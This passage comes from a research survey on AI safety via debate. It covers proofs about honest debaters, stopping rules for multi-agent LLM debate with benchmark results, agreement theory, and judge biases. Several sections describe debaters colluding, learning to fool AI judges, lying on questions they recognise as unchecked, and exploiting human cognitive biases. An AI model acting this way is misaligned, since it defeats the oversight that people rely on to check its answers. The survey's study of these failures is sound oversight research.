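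Honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters: each does best by following the rules honestly, whatever the other does. An honest Alice who can break her claim down suitably wins every run. Bob's method works against any lying Alice, so he doesn't need to learn how she tends to lie. The guarantee also holds for each question, not just on average. For Bob, though, it depends on repeated runs. At a sensitivity of 4 and a depth of 3, a lying Alice might win 63 runs out of 64, so a single run gives her little reason to be honest.

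Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better under the same assumptions. Suppose every split in an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the final claims are all different. Any method that reaches the right verdict with probability 1 − ε then needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d human judgments. For the example above, with a 1% error rate, the minimum is 63. The bound holds even if Bob is honest and the judge can see the entire argument.

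The lower bound assumes that the only way to learn about human judgment is to ask for it. Some results on computer-checked proofs get around similar limits by using the code of the program that does the checking. Li and colleagues doubt that this would work for human judgment, since nobody can read its code. They think it may be possible to make better use of Bob's own ability to solve problems, but they don't have a method.

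### How much the judge has to read

If Bob can find the error himself, the judge has much less to do. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, or yes-or-no values, that the judge must read to reach the right verdict. The debate can be much longer, because the judge reads only those bits.

In a calculation made up of s simple logical operations, each with two inputs, Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob points to one that is wrong. The judge reads log₂ s bits to see where Bob is pointing, then three more for the two inputs and Alice's result. The total is about 23 bits for a million operations and about 43 for a trillion.

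Brown-Cohen and colleagues then apply this method to the judge's own work. At the end of an ordinary debate, Alice writes out the calculation the judge would have done to reach a verdict, and Bob points to any mistake in it. For every problem that debate can settle in a polynomial number of turns, the judge then needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. The judge can't read much less than this. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, the judge has to read at least 20 bits, or at least 17 if the judge chooses at random what to read and accepts some errors.

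These figures measure reading, which doesn't translate directly into human time. Checking one logical operation takes a moment, but deciding whether a study has a serious flaw may take an expert all day. The result for the hardest problems also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the error. Without that power, Bob would have to go back to picking claims at random when an argument is obfuscated. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models need as little reading as their theory predicts.

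### What the proofs assume about the judge and the debaters

Most of these proofs assume that the judge is always right about the final claim. The exception is the version of doubly-efficient debate that samples human opinion, which treats the overall distribution of opinion as correct.

Even small random errors can matter. If the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true claims, an honest Alice would have about a 95% chance of losing at least once in 293 runs, so a single loss would no longer show that she had lied. The judge would have to compare how often she loses with how often an honest debater would, which takes many more runs. Systematic errors are worse, because repetition doesn't average them out and debaters can learn to exploit them.

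The judge also has to understand the final claim without the argument that led to it, which brings back the problem of ambiguity. And people have to agree on how the sub-claims support the conclusion. Bob can expose false claims about individual papers by checking them at random, but he can't show this way whether a majority of papers was the right test.

The proofs for prover-estimator debate and for the protocol by Li and colleagues also require the honest debater, Alice, to be able to answer the original question and every sub-claim she might have to defend. Human experts often can't do this. They may recognise the right answer because they have seen many similar cases, without being able to derive it from steps a layperson could follow. Barnes and Christiano think experts can be justifiably 90% confident in far more answers than they could support with such an argument in a reasonable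 time. If an AI system reaches answers in the same way, it may have no acceptable argument for a true answer, however long the debate lasts.

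## Ending when the debaters agree, and persuading the opponent as a goal

An argument that a layperson can't follow may still make sense to the other debater. A designer could therefore have each debater try to persuade its opponent instead of the judge, and end the debate when one succeeds.

The argumentation theorists Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe sorted dialogues by what the participants want from them. A persuasion dialogue starts from a conflict of opinions and ends when one party is persuaded. An inquiry starts from a need for proof and ends when the participants have proved the claim or shown that they can't. If the addition debate were a persuasion dialogue, it would end as soon as Bob accepted Alice's false total of 50,100. As an inquiry, it would continue until somebody checked the sum, even if both debaters already believed that total.

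Walton also separates the goal of each participant from the goal of the dialogue. In a persuasion dialogue, each side tries to persuade the other, but the dialogue is meant to resolve or clarify the issue. A designer who rewards debaters for persuading each other is relying on their efforts to serve that larger goal.

The best reason to rely on the opponent's agreement is that an informed opponent should be harder to fool than a lay judge. If Bob invents the two-week passport service, the traveller may well believe him, but Alice raised the passport problem and probably knows more about processing times. If she tries to refute Bob and ends up agreeing with him, her agreement is better evidence than the traveller's. Likewise, a debater who has read the whole story can recognise a misleading quotation that would fool a judge who hasn't.

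But this rule depends on Alice admitting that Bob has convinced her, which she won't do if she is rewarded for winning the verdict. The case for the rule therefore starts by assuming that debaters honestly report what they believe. Even honest debaters can agree on a wrong answer.

### What agreement between honest debaters proves

In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that two rational people who start with the same probabilities for everything (the same prior) can't "agree to disagree". If their estimates are common knowledge, meaning each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, the estimates must be equal. This holds even if neither knows the other's evidence, because each estimate is itself evidence.

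In *The Complexity of Agreement*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson shows how different discussion under Aumann's conditions is from ordinary conversation. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice tells him she thinks it is 90%. If both meet the conditions, Alice should expect Bob's new estimate to average 90%, not 10% or 15%.

Aaronson also showed that if Alice and Bob keep announcing their current estimates, they come within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after on the order of 1/(δε²) messages. To get within 10 percentage points with at least 90% probability, they need on the order of 1,000 messages, however much each of them knows. But the theorem only concerns whether they agree, and two people could agree immediately by ignoring all their evidence and saying 50%.

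Careful people can get stuck there too. In an example adapted from *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021), Alice and Bob each toss a coin in private and estimate the chance that the coins match. Both say 50%, so they agree immediately, but neither has learned anything about the other's coin. If either had said how their coin landed, the other would have known whether the coins matched.

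Frongillo and colleagues prove that agreement does imply accuracy when evidence has diminishing returns. This means that Alice's evidence must help someone who knows Bob's evidence no more than it helps someone who doesn't, and this must stay true as the conversation rules out possibilities. The coins violate this condition because learning Alice's coin reduces the expected squared error by 1/4 for someone who knows Bob's coin, and not at all for someone who doesn't.

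Facts in a debate often work like the coins. If Alice knows that the flight leaves in ten days and Bob knows that a passport takes two weeks, neither fact rules out Bali, but together they do. Debaters are more likely to notice this if they exchange reasons rather than only estimates. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) proves that the value of reaching agreement falls exponentially with the amount of communication the problem requires. Agreement may therefore be least informative on the questions that most need discussion.

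Exchanging bare answers is worse still. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) describes how rational agents can herd, settling on a bad choice even though together they have enough information to make a better one. Suppose agents answer a yes-or-no question in turn, and each has private evidence that points to the right answer two times in three. If the first two agents give the same answer, the third should copy them even if its own evidence points to the other answer. Its answer then adds no information, so everyone after it copies too. Such a group settles on the wrong answer one time in five, however large it is. A majority vote of 101 agents who answered independently would be wrong less than once in a thousand.

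When the theorem is applied to people, its most doubtful assumption is the common prior, which Aaronson thinks is misguided even as an idealisation. Copies of one AI model come much closer to sharing a prior. But *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) describes the theorem as concerning a prior that is both common and correct, and copies can just as easily share a wrong one.

### Unanimity, majority and entropy

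Most experiments with agreement rules use cooperative discussions like those Morandi studied, where no model has a side to defend. Researchers nonetheless call these discussions multi-agent debate.

Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, compared consensus and voting rules using three agents built on the same Llama 3 model, each with a different expert persona. Under the consensus rules, discussion stopped once more than half, more than two-thirds or all of the agents agreed. Under the voting rules, the agents discussed for three rounds and then voted. With the smaller Llama model, consensus scored an average of 2.8 points higher on knowledge tests, while voting scored 13.2 points higher on reasoning tests. Nearly all of voting's advantage came from murder mysteries and reading comprehension; on the third reasoning test the gap was 0.2 points. Consensus took 1.4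 rounds on average and voting took 3.4, but the comparison is uneven because the voting rules required three rounds of discussion first.

Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that consensus catches small factual errors because several agents check the same statement, while voting preserves different lines of reasoning. Model size may also matter. On legal questions, *L-MAD* (2026) found that consensus generally worked better for models with at least 30 billion parameters, and voting for models with about 8 billion. The smaller models tended to adopt the first or dominant argument uncritically.

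Bilgin, Sami and Licato (2026), in *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates*, applied several stopping rules to the same discussions:

- Early majority stops after the first round in which more than half the agents give the same answer.
- Unanimity waits until all of them do, and falls back on the majority if that never happens.
- Stance entropy stops when the answers are concentrated enough.
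- The judge rule has GPT-5-mini score every argument on eight qualities, such as evidence and logic. If the same answer scores highest in each of the first two rounds, it wins. Unanimity after the first round ends the discussion without a judge.

They also tried running all five rounds and choosing the answer with the highest average stated confidence.

Entropy measures how spread out the answers are. If pᵢ is the share of agents giving answer i, the entropy is

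H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

It is 0 when everyone agrees and 2 when the agents are spread evenly over four options. The discussion stops when H falls below

θ = H_max × (1 − e^(−0.14n)),

where n is the number of agents and H_max is the entropy of an even spread over all the options.

With three agents and four options, the entropy threshold is 0.69. A 2–1 split has an entropy of 0.92, so the agents have to be unanimous to stop. With seven agents the threshold rises to 1.25, so they can stop at a 4–3 split (0.99) but not at 4–2–1 (1.38), even though the leading answer is further ahead in the second case. The number of options also matters, because Bilgin and colleagues tuned the 0.14 on four-option questions. By their formula, five agents must be unanimous on a yes-or-no question, but with ten options they can stop at 2–2–1, when two answers are tied for the lead.

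The study used 100 questions from each of four sets: MMLU (four options), the harder MMLU-Pro (ten options), StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that combine several facts) and CUAD (yes-or-no questions about contracts). The panels had three, five or seven agents. Most consisted of copies of one model, but one mixed the three small models. These are the results for seven agents on MMLU-Pro, as percentage accuracy with the average number of generated tokens (word fragments) per question in brackets:

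| Rule | Phi-4-mini | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | Mixed small models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, no discussion | 39.0 (395) | 40.4 (458) | 51.4 (443) | 82.8 (979) | – |
| Early majority | 43.2 (4,801) | 46.4 (2,602) | 52.6 (2,176) | 82.6 (4,656) | 50.6 (2,919) |
| Unanimity | 43.0 (6,727) | 46.6 (4,119) | 51.4 (2,977) | 82.8 (4,989) | 50.8 (6,256) |
| Stance entropy | 45.0 (3,150) | 47.0 (1,860) | 53.8 (1,725) | 82.6 (4,656) | 51.0 (1,924) |
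| Stated confidence, five rounds | 42.4 (9,953) | 46.4 (7,295) | 53.0 (8,037) | 82.8 (18,425) | 50.0 (9,406) |
| Judge | 45.2 (4,550) | 46.8 (5,418) | 54.2 (2,567) | 83.0 (4,849) | 49.4 (6,237) |

Using stance entropy to end the small models' debates took the least compute and was no less accurate than waiting for unanimity. With 100 questions, most of the accuracy differences between rules are too small to mean much. For GPT-5-mini, the choice of rule hardly mattered, and seven agents used nearly five times as many tokens as one without a real gain. On contracts, one GPT-5-mini agent scored 83.4%, while the panels scored between 79.8% and 81.8%.

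The judge rule helped most when the judge was much stronger than the agents. On MMLU, it raised the accuracy of three Phi-4-mini agents from about 60% under early majority to 67%. This setup is quite different from scalable oversight, where the judge is weaker than the debaters.

### Waiting for opinions to settle

A designer might instead end the debate when further discussion stops changing anything. In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model discuss questions such as which of two answers was better. After each round, they fitted a curve to the number of copies that were right on each question. They stopped when the curve had barely moved for two rounds in a row (the largest gap between successive cumulative distributions was below 0.05). This took two to eight rounds instead of ten and lowered accuracy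 by at most about one point.

However, the method counts correct verdicts across a set of questions, so the correct answers must already be known. A developer could use it on old questions to choose a preset limit, but couldn't use it to decide when to stop discussing a new one.

Stable opinions may also be wrong. On one of the benchmarks, most panels had become either entirely right or entirely wrong by the second round. Similarly, Morandi's agreement scores were as high for wrong answers as for right ones.

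### Discussion compared with a plain vote

If several agents beat one, the benefit may come from having several answers to choose from rather than from the discussion. Bilgin and colleagues can't separate these effects because their agents spoke in turn, so even in the first round the later agents had seen earlier answers.

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared discussion among agents with a vote on their independent first answers. Averaged over seven benchmarks, one Qwen2.5-7B agent scored 72%, a vote among five agents scored 77%, and the best form of discussion scored 74%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62%, 72% and 70%. When every agent saw all the others' answers, five rounds of discussion scored lower than two with both models.

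They explain this with a model in which an agent's belief works like an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each answer. The agent draws a ball to choose its answer, then adds a ball of the matching colour for every answer it sees. If 60% of everyone's balls are the right colour, 60% of the new ones will be too, on average, so discussion leaves the expected belief at 60%. Voting does improve accuracy, since a majority vote of five independent agents who are each right 60% of the time is right 68% of the time.

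Hu and colleagues prove the opposite under different assumptions. If at least one agent starts with the right understanding of the question, and that understanding makes its response more convincing, discussion beats the initial vote. In their experiments, discussion won 15 of 22 comparisons with a vote, tied one and lost six. The differences ranged from a gain of 4 points to a loss of nearly 8.

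The main question is whether right answers influence the debaters more than wrong ones do. The urn model counts answers but ignores the arguments for them, which are supposed to be what makes debate work. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that expected belief in the right answer rises if agents also state their confidence and are more confident when they are right.

Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, tracked how often discussion among three copies of a model turned correct majorities wrong and wrong ones right on MMLU-Pro questions. In 6,525 discussions between locally run models, 251 correct majorities became wrong and 804 wrong ones became right. Keeping the first vote would have lowered accuracy by 8.5 points. Changes in both directions also occurred in models that reason at length before answering. With gpt-oss-20b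 at low reasoning effort, discussion made 43 of 1,384 correct majorities wrong and corrected 78 of 488 wrong ones.

Some of the benefit of discussion may come from breaking ties. In a follow-up, when ties counted as wrong, agents that revised their answers privately were 1.4 to 4.8 points less accurate than agents that discussed them. When ties instead received the average score of a random pick among the tied answers, private revision ranged from 1.6 points less accurate to 0.4 points more accurate than discussion. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) even found that copies of a model did better correcting themselves in isolation than in unguided discussion.

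### Agreeing without being persuaded

An agent that changes its answer may only be going along with the majority. *Silent Dissent* (2026) looked for signs of this in models' activations, the internal numbers a model computes while producing text. Agents first completed a statement alone, and some later yielded to a majority that disagreed. When the researchers hid or removed an agent's earlier answer, all four models tested still represented the intermediate fact behind it, even in agents that had given in. With the answer hidden, one small Qwen model also gave in 89% of the time, up from 8%. A debate that stops when everyone states the same answer could therefore stop before anyone is persuaded, though an internal trace of a fact isn't quite a belief.

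Telling agents to care about accuracy may not be enough. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) tried a prompt that offered a payoff for correct answers, modelled on experiments in which cash bonuses reduced partisan bias in people. The prompt didn't appear to reduce the number of agents switching from right to wrong answers.

Having agents answer independently first is a more promising remedy. When Kaesberg and colleagues had every agent draft a solution before seeing anyone else's, performance improved by up to 3.3%. A method that also restricted later communication improved it by up to 7.4%.

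Mixing models has had less clear results. Bilgin and colleagues' mixed panel scored about 51% on MMLU-Pro, roughly matching its best member alone, although its other two members scored only about 40%. A mixed panel is therefore useful if nobody knows which model is best, but seven copies of the best one did slightly better. Different models can also make the same mistakes. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best vote of three strong judge models was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge, because the judges shared most of their errors. Every discussion format did worse than its strongest member.

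### Agreement between debaters with something to lose

Cooperative agents may yield too easily. Debaters rewarded for winning won't yield at all, and those rewarded for agreeing can agree on anything. Avoiding both incentive problems would require making Bob's reward independent of whether he agrees, and he would still need a reason to examine Alice's argument carefully.

Even then, training Alice to persuade Bob would teach her to say whatever persuades him, which is judge hacking with Bob as a better-informed judge. Bob's knowledge protects him against some lies. But if he is a copy of Alice, he shares her blind spots, and she can learn which arguments work on him by finding out which work on her.

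*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) uses a compromise in its prompts. Each debater has instructions to defend an assigned answer before a judge, but also to reveal errors on either side, adopt valid points and converge on the best-supported conclusion. Training debaters with a reward for winning would discourage this cooperation, even if the prompt called for it.

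Agreement is safer to use as a stopping signal if we measure how often it has been right in the past. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) compares the current state of a discussion with similar states in past discussions with known answers. It calculates a cautious lower bound on how often those states led to the right answer, stops if the bound is high enough, and otherwise defers the decision. This treats unanimity as weak evidence if unanimous panels have often been wrong. But the method needs comparable questions with known answers, and training the debaters could change how reliable their agreement is.

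Disagreement may be the more useful signal for oversight. In nine of the model runs that Li, Liu and Yuen examined, disagreement among the first answers predicted well which correct majorities would later collapse. It also preceded many corrections, so the judge can't use it to choose an answer. But the judge can use it to identify questions that need a longer debate or a human check, provided that the debaters record their answers before they see each other's.

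## Whether debaters should argue to win or report what is true

A designer could also tell both debaters to say what they think is true, regardless of who agrees with them. Giving that instruction is much easier than rewarding a model for following it, and in training the reward matters more. Most designs instead reward each debater for winning the judge's verdict, in the hope that telling the truth is the best way to win.

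### The case for arguing to win

The main attraction of rewarding debaters for winning is that it doesn't assume they are honest. A developer who already knew a model was honest could just ask it for the answer. If Alice exaggerates how long it takes to get a passport, Bob gains by pointing this out, even if he has no interest in the truth.

The debaters need opposed interests, or they may collude. Kovařík and Carey (2019) describe this collusion in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* as "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me".

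*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's plan for making advanced AI safe, covers debate. In an online exchange about the plan, a sceptic objected that debate seems to require a partner that wants to get at the truth. A defender replied that the designer sets up a game in which honesty is the winning strategy. The theorems about such games assume that the debaters are capable enough, but not that they have any particular goal, so only the judge has to want the truth.

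The defender admitted two weaknesses. The theorems often prove that honesty is a winning strategy without proving that it is the only one, so training could settle on another. Training may also fail to find the strategy the theorems describe.

The sceptic thought it reasonable to assume that a human judge would try to pick the right answer, but much of the training would use an AI judge, and somebody has to make sure that it does the same. Google DeepMind suggests using the previous generation of AI, once developers have aligned it, to judge the next. The sceptic expected each generation to inherit the flaws of the last. The defender thought the flaws might be passed on or might be corrected, because a stronger model is also better at finding the situations in which a model misbehaves, and developers can then train its successor on them.

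### Whether lying is harder than refuting a lie

The argument for rewarding victory rests on the conjecture by Irving and colleagues that lying is harder than refuting a lie. One reason to believe it is that debaters are committed to every claim they make. In an example from Kovařík and Carey, the debaters disagree about whether a photograph shows a dog or a cat, and the judge can inspect only one pixel. One debater says that a brown patch in the middle is the dog's ear, and the other says it is a white cat's collar. Their claims become more specific until they disagree about the colour of a single pixel, which the judge then inspects. A liar has to keep every claim consistent with the picture, because the opponent needs to find only one that isn't.

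Refuting a lie is harder when the judge lacks the concepts needed to follow the refutation. Suppose an inventor shows your boss a box that supposedly produces electricity forever. You say that perpetual motion is impossible, but your boss has never studied physics. The inventor plugs in a lamp, it lights up, and your boss is convinced. You could narrow the dispute to an experiment your boss can perform, but if your boss has never heard of energy, he may not see why the experiment matters.

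The conjecture also assumes that the judge stays open to correction. If some sequence of words could affect a judge the way malicious code affects a computer, Bob couldn't undo the damage by explaining what Alice had done.

Training Alice to win rewards her for telling the truth if Bob can talk the judge out of false answers more often than true ones. If he succeeds against 40% of her lies and 20% of her true answers, she wins 60% of the time by lying and 80% of the time by telling the truth. She should therefore tell the truth, even though the judge believes most of her lies. If Bob did equally well against both, she would have no reason to prefer the truth.

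Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, turned this comparison into a measurement called the agent score difference:

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability the judge gives to the right answer after an AI argues for it, and p(false) is the probability the judge gives to the wrong answer after the AI argues for that one. The two numbers come from separate runs, so they don't have to add up to 1. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the score is about 0.29. A positive score means the AI does better by arguing for the truth.

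The judge's accuracy can hide this incentive. Suppose the judge believes whatever the AI says. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time on a sample of school arithmetic problems, so this judge would be right just as often. But the judge would also believe a lie, so both probabilities are 1 and the agent score difference is 0. The judge is accurate only because the model already tends to argue for the right answer, and it gives the model no incentive to keep doing so.

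In their experiment, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues replaced the logarithms with squared errors to avoid infinite scores. Their formula makes the score twice the difference between the two probabilities, so it can't exceed 2.

| Method | What the judge has to go on | Agent score difference |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Arguments for both answers | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone | No arguments | 1.24 |
| One-sided argument | One argument for one answer | 1.23 |
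| Consultancy | One adviser, whom the judge can question | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate rewarded truth-telling the most, and the number of turns made no significant difference. Consultancy did far worse than a single argument, apparently because the adviser used the judge's questions to mislead further. More persuasive models also had more to gain from telling the truth in debate, which is encouraging if the pattern continues as models improve.

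The test was small, with 100 arithmetic problems and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The judge could solve most of the problems alone, and debate did modestly better than that baseline. The debaters were also following instructions to argue for one side, so the test didn't show what they would learn if rewarded for winning. An average can also hide the cases that matter most. If lying gets more reward than honesty on one question in 50 and a model can recognise those questions, it can learn to lie on them and be honest on the rest. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst scores as well as the average.

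### The case for critics who say what they think

Rewarding debaters for winning can force them to defend a falsehood. When the designer assigns opposite sides, one debater must defend a falsehood in every debate, and a model trained this way gets as much practice defending wrong answers as right ones. The 2018 game avoids this by letting both debaters give the same answer. A critic rewarded only for rejections, as in the 2026 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, has to argue against a correct answer whenever the proposer is right.

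A critic that objects to everything also gives the judge less information. Suppose 60% of a proposer's answers are right, and the critic can tell right answers from wrong ones 80% of the time. If the critic says what it thinks, its agreement raises the chance that the answer is right to 86%, and its disagreement lowers it to 27%. If it always objects, the chance is still 60% after the objection, and the judge learns something only by checking the critic's reasons, which a weak judge may be unable to do.

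This is a good reason to let critics agree, as Elasky and colleagues did. But their critics weren't trained on the judge's verdicts. A critic rewarded whenever the judge sided with it would learn to guess what the judge already thought and say that. The judge would then learn very little from the critic's agreement, even though nobody had forced the critic to take a side.

Rewarding debaters for winning rewards whatever influences the judge, not only true arguments. In their summary of the 2026 experiments, Kenton and colleagues report that training a model against an AI judge teaches it to fool the judge, and that adding an opponent reduces the problem. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) argues that even a correct verdict doesn't determine what else the arguments have led the judge to believe.

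### Rewarding truth without knowing the answer

Since the developer can't check the answers, a reward for truth has to depend on something else the developer can observe. Whatever that is, a model can learn to produce it without being honest.

One option is to train critics on questions with known answers and hope that their honesty carries over to other questions. Elasky and colleagues chose programming and logic for their experiments because a program can check the answers, although their long-term interest is in work such as research proposals and experimental plans. But a model that can tell which questions have checkable answers could learn to be honest only on those.

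The designer could also reward consistency. If the inventor with the electric box is an AI system, a copy that doesn't know about the box will probably admit under cross-examination that perpetual motion is impossible. An honest debater gives the same answer whether or not it knows about the box, so punishing contradictions favours honesty. But a model that tells the same lie in every situation would escape punishment. The designer also has to decide which contradictions matter, since a debater has more chances to contradict itself on minor points in a long argument.

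Kovařík and Carey mention two other possibilities. The first, an idea from Stuart Armstrong, is to measure how much a debater's statements improve the judge's score on an exam. This rewards teaching instead of persuasion, but somebody has to write an exam with known answers. The other is to hold a second debate about whether one of the debaters argued fairly in the first, although that might be even harder to judge than the original question. Demski's penalties for refuted claims have a similar limitation, because the judge decides what counts as a refutation.

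No reward can make a debater report a fact that it doesn't know. If both debaters wrongly believed that the box worked, the debate would reach the wrong conclusion even if they were honest. The realistic goal is to get a model to report what it believes, so both approaches are meant to produce the same behaviour. The disagreement is over whether a debater that wants to win will do best by reporting what it believes.

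### When the truth wins

Kovařík and Carey study this question with a mathematical model. In the model, two debaters who know everything about the world each choose an answer, take turns presenting arguments, and receive zero-sum rewards from a judge. A debate promotes truth if debaters who play perfectly always give accurate answers.

In a simple version called feature debate, the world is a long list of facts, and each argument reveals one of them. The debaters can't lie about a fact because the judge could check it. The judge starts with accurate probabilities and updates them correctly on each fact, but doesn't allow for the debaters having chosen which facts to reveal. Each debater reveals N facts. If the judge's final estimate is e and the answers are a₁ and a₂, the first debater's reward is

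|e − a₂| − |e − a₁|

and the second debater gets the negative of this. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate therefore wins.

If the right answer depends on no more than N facts, the debate reaches it, because an honest debater can reveal all of those facts alone. With one more relevant fact, the debate can fail completely.

Suppose the debate is about whether an old machine will run, which requires all 20 of its parts to work. The judge thinks each part has an even chance of working. In fact, all 20 work, but each debater can reveal only ten facts. Alice says the machine will run and reveals ten working parts. Bob says it won't and reveals facts about the paint and the serial number. The judge puts the chance that the other ten parts all work at 1 in 1,024, so Bob wins even though every fact he revealed was true. If Alice wants to win, she should give Bob's answer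 too, so both debaters will say the machine is almost certain to fail even though they know it works.

Kovařík and Carey call this kind of question unfair, because one side needs a longer argument than the other. Other questions make the debate unstable. Suppose the judge has to decide whether the machine has an odd or even number of faults, and faults are rare. Each time a debater reveals a fault, the judge confidently assumes there are no more and changes sides, so the last debater to reveal one wins.

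A debater can also stall with true but misleading facts. The passport problem could be one if Bob has to use a turn to explain that an expedited service solves it. Alice can then raise another solvable problem, and keep going until the judge runs out of patience. If each solution takes several turns to explain, she needs only a few such problems.

In the model, when each fact is independent evidence about the answer, the order of the arguments doesn't affect the final odds, and both debaters should start with their strongest. Suppose Alice is right and has five arguments. The first multiplies the odds in her favour by 8, the second by 4 and the others by 2 each. Bob has two arguments, which multiply the odds in his favour by 16 and 2. If the odds start even, the judge favours Bob by 2 to 1 after one argument each and is undecided after two. After three, the judge favours Alice by 2 to 1,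 and after all the arguments, by 8 to 1. The judge's error at any point depends on how much evidence each side has left.

This also gives the judge a stopping rule. If the debaters present their strongest arguments first, no later argument can be stronger than the last one from the same side. The judge can stop once the losing debater couldn't catch up even if all their remaining arguments were as strong as their last one. In the example, Bob's third argument is irrelevant, so he has nothing useful left and the judge can end the debate.

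Debate also works well when no single detail matters too much. Kovařík and Carey consider a sequence of facts, each half as important as the one before, in a debate where each argument reveals one more binary digit of a fact. If L measures how strongly the answer depends on these facts overall, the error after N rounds is at most L/2^⌊√N⌋, where ⌊√N⌋ is the square root of N rounded down. With L equal to 1, this bound is 1/8 after nine rounds and less than 1/1,000 after 100.

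The model gives developers a warning sign they can check for without knowing the right answer, by holding the same debate twice and swapping who goes first. If the swap moves the judge's final estimate from 30% to 70%, at least one of those estimates must be 20 points or more from the truth. But passing this test doesn't prove much, because the verdict can be wrong even when the order makes no difference, as in the machine example.

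Feature debate leaves out the broad claims that made lying difficult in the photograph example. If Alice could truthfully claim that all 20 parts worked and challenge Bob to name one that didn't, the judge would only have to check the part he named, and Bob would lose immediately. Kovařík and Carey think that claims like this may be critical to debate's success. Rewarding debaters for winning is therefore most promising when a false answer implies something specific that the opponent can find and the judge can check. When the truth depends on more than a debater can show, a truthful report would be more useful, but the judge would need some other reason to trust it.

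### Judges who keep making the same mistake

Real judges also misjudge individual arguments. Random errors do the least harm. Suppose Alice would win 90% of debates by telling the truth and 30% by lying. If the judge reverses one verdict in five at random, she wins 74% by telling the truth and 38% by lying. Honesty still gives her an advantage, though it shrinks from 60 points to 36.

Systematic errors in judging can reverse the debaters' incentive to be honest. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a model trained through debate is safe. Because of such errors, the argument requires limits on how far human judgments can be from reality and how far the AI judge that imitates them can be from the human judgments. The sketch leaves open how low these errors have to be.

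In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether debaters could exploit human biases. They generated debates about four detective stories and rewrote one side's arguments to add unnecessary jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early claim meant to anchor the judge's opinion. The rewritten side accused the real culprit in half of the rewritten debates and an innocent suspect in the other half. Each of 369 participants judged one debate.

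The rewriting moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. The four techniques had similar estimated effects, none of which was statistically significant by itself. Since the techniques could help either side, rewarding a model for winning could teach it to use them whether or not it was telling the truth.

The experiment didn't test whether an opponent could expose these tricks, because Liu and colleagues left the other side's speeches unchanged when they rewrote the arguments. They also kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one AI judge, which may have made the effect larger than usual. The 30% of participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it less often than the others (48% against 63%). This suggests that pointing out a trick might help, although people who notice tricks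 may also be better judges.

Participants were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This gap would be a bad sign by Kovařík and Carey's test, but the two stories in which the truthful side spoke first may just have been easier than the two in which it spoke second.

A judge's existing beliefs are another source of systematic error. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025), people judged factual claims with the help of either AI debaters or a single AI adviser. Debate improved accuracy by 15.2% among people with mainstream views, but by only 4.7% among sceptics who had initially misjudged the claims. AI judges are also biased. For the three best judge models in *SLMJury*, 60–65% of errors came from accepting wrong answers, so a proposer facing such a judge has an advantage over its critic.

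A designer could use a jury instead of one judge. Liu and colleagues cite *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*, by Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), among the research on the benefits and vulnerabilities of juries. The classic argument for juries, from the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, is also the argument for a vote among agents. It assumes that judges are usually right and that their errors are independent. If an argument fools 60% of judges, adding judges makes the verdict worse. A majority of three is right only 35% of the time, and a majority of 11 only 25%.

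AI judges often share their errors as well. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 83 cases in which one judge model was confidently wrong. The median verdict of three other models repeated the error in 82 of them. Across seven evaluation sets, no jury that used the median verdict clearly beat the best single judge.

Better ways of combining verdicts can help if only some of the judges are unreliable. *RoPoLL* shows that a single corrupted judge can bias an ordinary poll without limit, and proposes a method that tolerates corruption in up to half of the jury. But such methods need a reliable majority, so they can't help when the same argument misleads nearly every judge.

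If the designer knows which way the judges are biased, changing the voting threshold might compensate for it. The Mishnah, an early collection of Jewish law discussed in *when consensus acquits*, required a majority of one to acquit a defendant but a majority of two to convict. Similarly, a jury of AI judges that tends to accept wrong answers could require a larger majority to accept an answer than to reject it. The designer would need questions with known answers to set the threshold, and might have to reset it as the debaters learned which arguments still persuaded enough judges.

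## Whether judges reach the right answer after a debate

Debate fails as a method if the judge picks the wrong answer, no matter what ends the debate or what the debaters aim for. Experimenters can measure how often this happens without training any models. They take questions with known answers, instruct two copies of a model to argue for opposite sides, show a judge the transcript and check the verdict.

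### Accuracy, win rates and calibration

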